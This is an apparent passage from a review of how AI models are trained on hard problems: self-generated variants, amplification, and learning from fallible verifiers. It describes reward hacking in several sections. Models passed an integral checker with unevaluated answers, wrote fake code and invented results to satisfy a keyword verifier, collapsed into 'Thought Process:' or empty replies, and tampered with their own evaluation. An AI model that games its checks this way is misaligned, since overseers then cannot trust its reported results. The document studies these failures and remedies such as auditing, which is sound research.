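| Mathlib's definitions and theorems | the library, plus about 100 elementary theorems | material for new proofs |
| Problems in ordinary language | about 1 million | source of the 80 million Lean statements |
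| Problems that experts wrote in Lean | about 2,500 for the translator and 3,500 for reinforcement learning | examples and training tasks |
| Example pairs of problems and variants | 791 | instructions for writing variants |

AlphaProof therefore resembles the original AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero, since it starts by imitating human work. Hubert and colleagues report no run without the human proofs, so how much those proofs contributed is unknown. The proofs were of other theorems, and the team kept the Lean proofs of the test problems out of training. An open problem has no reference solution, but anyone can still write down the conjecture and give the system a library of known mathematics.

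### LADDER: easier integrals from the model

A much smaller experiment tests whether a model can write useful variants for itself. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) collected 110 integrals, about half of them written by GPT-4o, that GPT-4o could solve but Llama-3.2-3B could not. They set 100 aside for testing and generated about 500 variants of each of the other ten, using a model-written list of ways to make integrals easier or harder. They then trained Llama on the variants with GRPO.

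SOAR has no independent check on the answers to its generated questions, but a program can check an integral without a reference answer. Suppose the model gives $-1/x$ as the integral of $1/x^2$. Between 2 and 2.1, $-1/x$ rises by $1/2 - 1/2.1 = 0.0238$, which matches a numerical estimate of the area under $1/x^2$. LADDER's checker makes this comparison on five short intervals and allows a 1% error.

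| Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy on the test integrals |
|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 1% |
| Before training, ten attempts | 2% |
| Trained on the ten original integrals | at most 3%, then 0% |
| Trained on the variants | 82% |

This is one of the largest gains from self-written problems, but the control with ten integrals doesn't isolate the effect of using easier problems, because the successful run also had about 500 times as many. Training on 5,000 integrals as hard as those ten would test whether easier problems were necessary, and training on ordinary textbook exercises would test whether the model had to derive the easier problems from the hard ones.

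The variants weren't always easier, either. In the paper's example, the original problem is to integrate $(x^2+1)/(x^4+2x^2+1)$. The denominator is $(x^2+1)^2$, so this reduces to $1/(x^2+1)$, a standard exercise. The first variant, $x^2/(x^4+1)$, is supposedly simpler but takes much more work. The program can still mark attempts at it correctly, so a misjudged variant wastes some computation but doesn't train the model on a wrong answer.

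The checker was less reliable than Lean. In early runs, models could pass by returning the original integral unevaluated, because it has the right numerical value. Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters against such answers.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on 9,000 variants of questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Its score on the 20-question qualifying exam for 2025 rose from 50% to 73%. Further training at test time, on variants of the questions it still failed, raised this to 90%. The 90% counts a question as solved if the model got it right at any point during 100 training steps, so it isn't comparable with the single-attempt scores. Without the earlier training on variants, the same test-time training solved none of the additional questions, which suggests the model first needed broader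 practice with integrals.

### Open problems in 2026

AI systems have since gone beyond contest problems. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many more results on open problems, along with Lean versions of proofs. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent.

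On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

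The companies have disclosed much less about how they trained these models than has been published about AlphaProof's training. OpenAI calls its system an "internal frontier model". The proofs show that models can solve problems for which nobody had a reference solution, but without details of the training, they aren't evidence for self-play, generated variants or any other particular remedy.

People still contributed to the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Choosing a useful easier problem is the kind of help that Go players get automatically from a matched opponent.

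Lean can check a proof too long for anyone to read, but people still have to make sure that it proves the intended theorem (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). They need to understand the formal statement and its definitions, which is far less work than following 17 million lines of proof. Checking the statement doesn't get harder as the proof gets longer or the prover gets stronger.

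## Amplification and training beyond human ability under weak oversight

A proof checker can confirm a proof that no person could have found, but few tasks have such a checker. No program can decide whether a new transit system will serve a city well, and someone who couldn't design a better one may not be able to judge a proposal. Iterated amplification is a plan for training models on such tasks. The model works with extra time, search or copies of itself, then trains to match what it produced with that help.

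### Training a model to match its amplified self

The plan extends expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced for the board game Hex. As in AlphaGo Zero, a neural network (the apprentice) learns from a tree search (the expert) that it also guides. The apprentice learned to play about as well as the search it imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the apprentice then won 97% of games against the original search, whereas a search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. In each round the apprentice can at most reach the expert's level, so learning stops once search no longer improves on the network's own choices.

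In Hex, as in Go, the rules decide who won. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, keep the loop but do without any external measure of success. They worry that trainers who can't measure what they want will fall back on a convenient substitute, such as users' satisfaction ratings, and that a model trained hard on those ratings may learn to manipulate users. Their loop works like this:

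1. A person receives a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that answer directly, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round.

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) gives the example of a model that can't answer whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but can state that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for those two figures can work out that sugar is about six times more soluble, and the model can then learn to give that answer itself.

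At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns to answer only the questions the person can answer alone. Its answers then help the person with slightly harder questions. Collaboration between copies of the model can be very inefficient and still work, because ten copies that do only 10% better than one still give the model something to learn from.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-coded procedure in place of the person. In one task, the model is given a fixed shuffle of 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. To find the item's position after 12 shuffles, the procedure gets its position after six from one copy of the model, then uses another copy to apply six more. It can look up the result of a single shuffle. The model learned nearly as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though each question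 took about twice as much computation. The procedure supplied 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

These results show that the loop can work without a reward, but not that people can find useful subquestions for real problems, because each task already had a known way to divide it. The tasks also started small and grew whenever the model reached 85% accuracy, a curriculum that ordinary training on correct answers needed too.

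Amplification can turn a zero-success task into one the system often solves. In the earlier ten-step problem, the model gets each step right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If something can check each step, the model can repeat a step until it passes, and solving the problem takes about 33 step attempts on average. Without that check, repeating steps helps much less, because the system has no way to select the correct version. If the model has no chance of getting a step right, repeating it doesn't help even with a check.

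### Long addition without an answer key

Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, ran such a loop on long addition with ByT5, a language model with 582 million parameters. Their system, SECToR, uses the method children learn at school, which turns a seven-digit sum into a six-digit one. To add 4,718,295 and 3,106,847, the model adds the last digits, 5 + 7 = 12, writes down 2 and carries 1, which leaves 471,829 + 310,684 + 1. If the model can do six-digit sums directly, it answers 782,514 and puts the 2 on the end to get 7,825,142.

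A script first generated training examples with up to six digits. Some showed the answer directly and others showed one step of the school method. After this training, the model could apply the step to seven-digit sums almost perfectly, but it did poorly when it had to answer them directly. From then on it produced all its own training data:

1. It shortened each new sum by one digit and answered the rest directly, then shortened it again, up to five times. The most common of the five answers became its answer.
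2. It solved the same sum with the two numbers swapped, and SECToR discarded the sum if the answers differed.
3. It trained to give the remaining answers directly, and then moved on to sums with one more digit.

The model taught itself 22 further lengths, from 7 to 28 digits, before the loop failed at 29. Without writing out any steps, the final model was right at least 98% of the time on sums of up to 29 digits, 88% at 30 digits, 52% at 32 and 2% at 34. Zhang and Parkes attribute the failure to accumulated errors, since each round trains on the previous round's mistakes. If the model had lost 1% of its accuracy in every round, it would have kept only about 80% after 22 rounds, so the checks kept errors rare over many rounds.

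These checks catch occasional slips better than consistent mistakes. A model that always fails to carry will give the same wrong answer when the numbers swap places, and its five answers may also agree.

People supplied the school method of addition, which works for numbers of any length, but gave the model no answers to sums with more than six digits. For most hard tasks, nobody knows a comparable way to reduce the problem to a slightly easier one.

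### When the amplified system fails too

In his essay, paulfchristiano describes a limit on amplification that he calls an obstruction. It is a division of all possible models into a weaker and a stronger group, such that amplifying a model from the weaker group never produces anything as good as a model from the stronger one. His example is a team that has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, where each member works for only one day and has never encountered calculus. One day may be too short for any of them to understand the theory, so the team would have to write correct sentences about ideas that no member understands. He leaves open whether any way of organising the team could do this.

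How an obstruction affects training depends on the verifier. With an exact verifier, every attempt by the amplified system gets a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing, just as when it trained alone. Without a verifier, the amplified system still produces an answer, and the model learns to repeat it. Christiano and colleagues' hand-coded procedure returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, which keeps some wrong answers out of the training data but gives the model no right answer to learn.

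### Finding a success, recognising it and having suitable tasks

Amplification mainly helps a model find a success. Training also needs a way to recognise that success, and tasks on which both are possible. One of these can be easy when another is hard. For example, the factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to check. A model can write a plausible ten-year economic plan in a minute, but nobody will know for ten years whether it works.

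Imported solutions help a model find answers only to tasks that someone has already solved, and they don't help anyone judge an attempt at an unsolved task. A generated curriculum supplies tasks, but each one still needs a verifier. Yang and colleagues warn that if the model, its tasks and its judge develop together, they may adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stalls or declines.

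### How a fallible verifier treats rare successes

Weak oversight means supervision by people or models that can't do the task themselves and judge attempts with errors. Suppose a model succeeds with probability $p$, and its verifier accepts a share $t$ of correct attempts and a share $f$ of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose the true success rate is 0.01%, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones. A million attempts then include 100 correct ones and 9,999 accepted errors, so only about 1% of accepted attempts are correct. If a hint raises the success rate to 20%, a million attempts include 200,000 correct ones and 8,000 accepted errors, so about 96% of accepted attempts are correct. The same verifier is far more useful with the hint, provided that the hint doesn't also make wrong attempts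 more likely to pass. A hint that reveals the answer could do that, because attempts with bad reasoning would more often reach the correct answer.

Real judges can be much worse than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, a language model judging answers to MATH-500 problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The table applies both sets of error rates to three success rates.

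| True success rate | Accepted attempts that are correct, 1% of errors accepted | The same, with the MATH-500 judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 96% | 38% |

With an exact verifier, a group of eight failures gives GRPO no learning signal. If the verifier accepts 1% of errors, about 7.7% of such groups contain an accepted error, which gets the same advantage, 7/8, as a real success would. At a true success rate of 0.01%, about one group in 1,250 contains a real success, while about 97 contain an accepted error, so most of the learning signal rewards errors.

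That doesn't always ruin training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse errors that occur at random, and find that the direction of learning depends on

$$J = t - f$$

Correct answers become more common on average if $J$ is positive and rarer if it is negative. In the example above, $J$ is 0.99. The verifier accepts every correct attempt but accepts any particular kind of wrong attempt only 1% of the time, so the pushes towards errors largely cancel out. Rad and colleagues' equation still implies that accepting 1% of errors makes learning about ten times slower at a success rate of 0.01%, compared with about 2% slower at a success rate of 20%. If the success rate is exactly zero, it stays at zero in their model however good the verifier is.

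Their experiments with a small Qwen model on programming problems confirmed that learning reverses when $J$ turns negative. Other experiments show more damage than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, although Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards.

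### Errors that the model can learn to cause

Random verifier errors cancel out because the model can't learn to trigger them. Many real errors follow a pattern, and training can reinforce it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) built such errors into an otherwise exact verifier for sums of decimal numbers.

One version of the verifier accepted every reply that contained the word "python". The model learned to write fake code followed by an invented result, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the exact verifier. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to replies that still contained real arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Another version accepted answers that were close to the correct one. Within about 50 steps, nearly every wrong attempt passed, which left the model little to learn from.

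The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer let through fewer errors than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results. This was because training kept pushing the model's answers in one direction. Systematic rejections did much less harm. When the verifier rejected every reply in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved.

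These models solved about 20% of the sums before training, so they always had some real successes to learn from. On a zero-success task, there would be none to offset the errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that could tamper with their own evaluation, in which tampering succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce. Models can also exploit judges that nobody has deliberately weakened. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies, like the models that learned to exploit PRMs.

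Judges can also get worse as the model they oversee gets better. One verifier without access to reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The verifier therefore made both errors most often where a model training past its supervisors would need it most, although the study tested it on finished answers and not during training.

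### Checking the verifier

A second verifier would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. Two independent verifiers that each accept 1% of incorrect attempts would both accept only 0.01% of them, which would raise the share of correct attempts among those accepted from 1% to 50% in the example with a 0.01% success rate. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models judging together provide about as much information as two independent votes. In amplification, an overseer made of copies of the model in training will probably miss many of the same errors as that model.

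Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a training record alone can't show which accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, and only one kind is correct. The record of attempts and rewards looks the same whether A or B is correct. Any change to training that suppresses B helps if A is correct and does harm if B is, and collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't show which is the case.

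Their remedy is to audit a sample of accepted answers to find out whether they are truly correct. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the decline. Egashira and colleagues similarly replaced their faulty verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier every ten steps was enough to prevent most of the levelling off, but preventing collapse required using it every second step.

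Auditing some attempts can take less work than judging all of them, but someone still has to know the right answers for the audited ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped a model trained on its own majority votes from collapsing, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully; labeling random ones didn't help. If nobody can audit a task reliably, the best substitute may be auditing similar tasks with known answers, which works only if the verifier makes the same kinds of error on both.

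How well a model learns from weak supervision also depends on its earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on very few problems, with wrong labels, or with rewards derived from their own outputs. Qwen models improved under all three conditions in mathematics and science, where they had extensive pretraining. Llama models usually didn't, and Qwen did worse on graph puzzles. Llama began to improve under all three conditions after fine-tuning on explicit reasoning, but not after fine-tuning on final solutions alone.

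Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that a model had solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts. They also left the smaller models out of the graph experiments because those models never succeeded. Their results therefore show when weak supervision can improve an existing ability, but not whether it can help on zero-success tasks.

### Whether human solutions set a ceiling

One view is that a training method that relies on human solutions cannot exceed human ability. Zhang and Parkes take a more cautious position in their introduction, calling superhuman performance a challenging prospect for models trained solely on existing data. The opposite view is that a model given help with solved problems learns skills, such as checking special cases or breaking a problem into parts, that it can then use on unsolved ones.

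The AI proofs of open problems in 2026 rule out the strictest version of the first view, since those models proved theorems that no person had proved, however much they had learned from human work. But without details of the models' training, it is unclear whether help with solved problems led to the proofs. POPE provides more direct evidence of carry-over, because training with its solution prefixes also improved accuracy on contest problems outside the training set. This evidence is weaker, however, because people had solved those problems too, and the model could already solve some of them before this training.

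Research on easy-to-hard generalisation trains models on easy tasks and measures their performance on harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting early results. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that training on easy examples often worked about as well on hard questions as training on hard examples. The same year, Sun and colleagues found that this didn't necessarily hold for models that answer questions, but that it could hold for reward models, which judge answers. If so, the ability to judge answers might generalise to harder problems better than the ability to produce them, although the PRMs discussed earlier also lost much of their accuracy on olympiad problems.

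Kordi and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on it. They sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between levels grew, and at large gaps it sometimes made a model worse. Human ratings of difficulty, such as school grade, matched the model-based measure poorly, so problems that a person chooses as easier may not be easier for a model.

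Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so their results may understate what other training methods can do. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods and found that training on easy tasks improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain fine-tuning, with GRPO doing best. *MetaLint* (2025) found a similar difference when it trained models on simple rules of good programming style and tested them on harder ones. Fine-tuning alone made Qwen3-4B worse on the harder rules, but further training on preferences between answers encouraged generalisation. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), models trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with few turns could solve cubes up to two turns further from the solution.

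In these successful cases, the harder task mostly needed more of the same procedure. But *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that training gave almost no benefit, and sometimes did harm, when the test presented the same procedure in a different representation. The evidence therefore supports carry-over to somewhat harder versions of familiar tasks, but less so to an open problem that needs a new idea.

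### Strong models with weak supervisors

Weak-to-strong generalisation concerns how well a supervisor can recognise correct answers, rather than how difficult the tasks are. In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, a strong model trained on labels from a weaker model. The strong model often became more accurate than its supervisor, which makes the setup a possible stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

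A strong model can outperform its weak supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes have no pattern. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 30% of examples at random. The simplest rule that fits most of the labels may still be the correct one, and a strong model that already represents that rule can find it. If the supervisor always mislabels the same kind of example, the strong model can learn the mistake as easily as the rule. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tries to limit dependence on one supervisor by letting the strong model learn how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The strong model usually gave the most weight to the best one, without being told how accurate they were. This should help less when all the supervisors share the same error.

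The theory assumes that the strong model already has much of the required knowledge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual assumption, which is that the supervisor only draws out what the strong model knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a result of this kind for small neural networks, assuming that the strong network learned the task's relevant features in pretraining.

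Not every zero-success task meets that assumption. The Qwen models that failed problems only with thinking off could already solve them, whereas the small model on the star graphs first had to practise on smaller graphs. A weak supervisor has a reasonable chance of helping in the first case. In the second, even a perfect judge would have found no correct solutions to approve.

Researchers can study training under weak oversight on tasks that have exact checkers by using the checker only to grade the final test. They could give a model help on problems it can learn to solve and train it under a fallible judge on problems it had failed thousands of times. A second model would get the same training without the help. If the first model solved more of the previously failed problems than the second, the help would have carried over despite the judge's errors.
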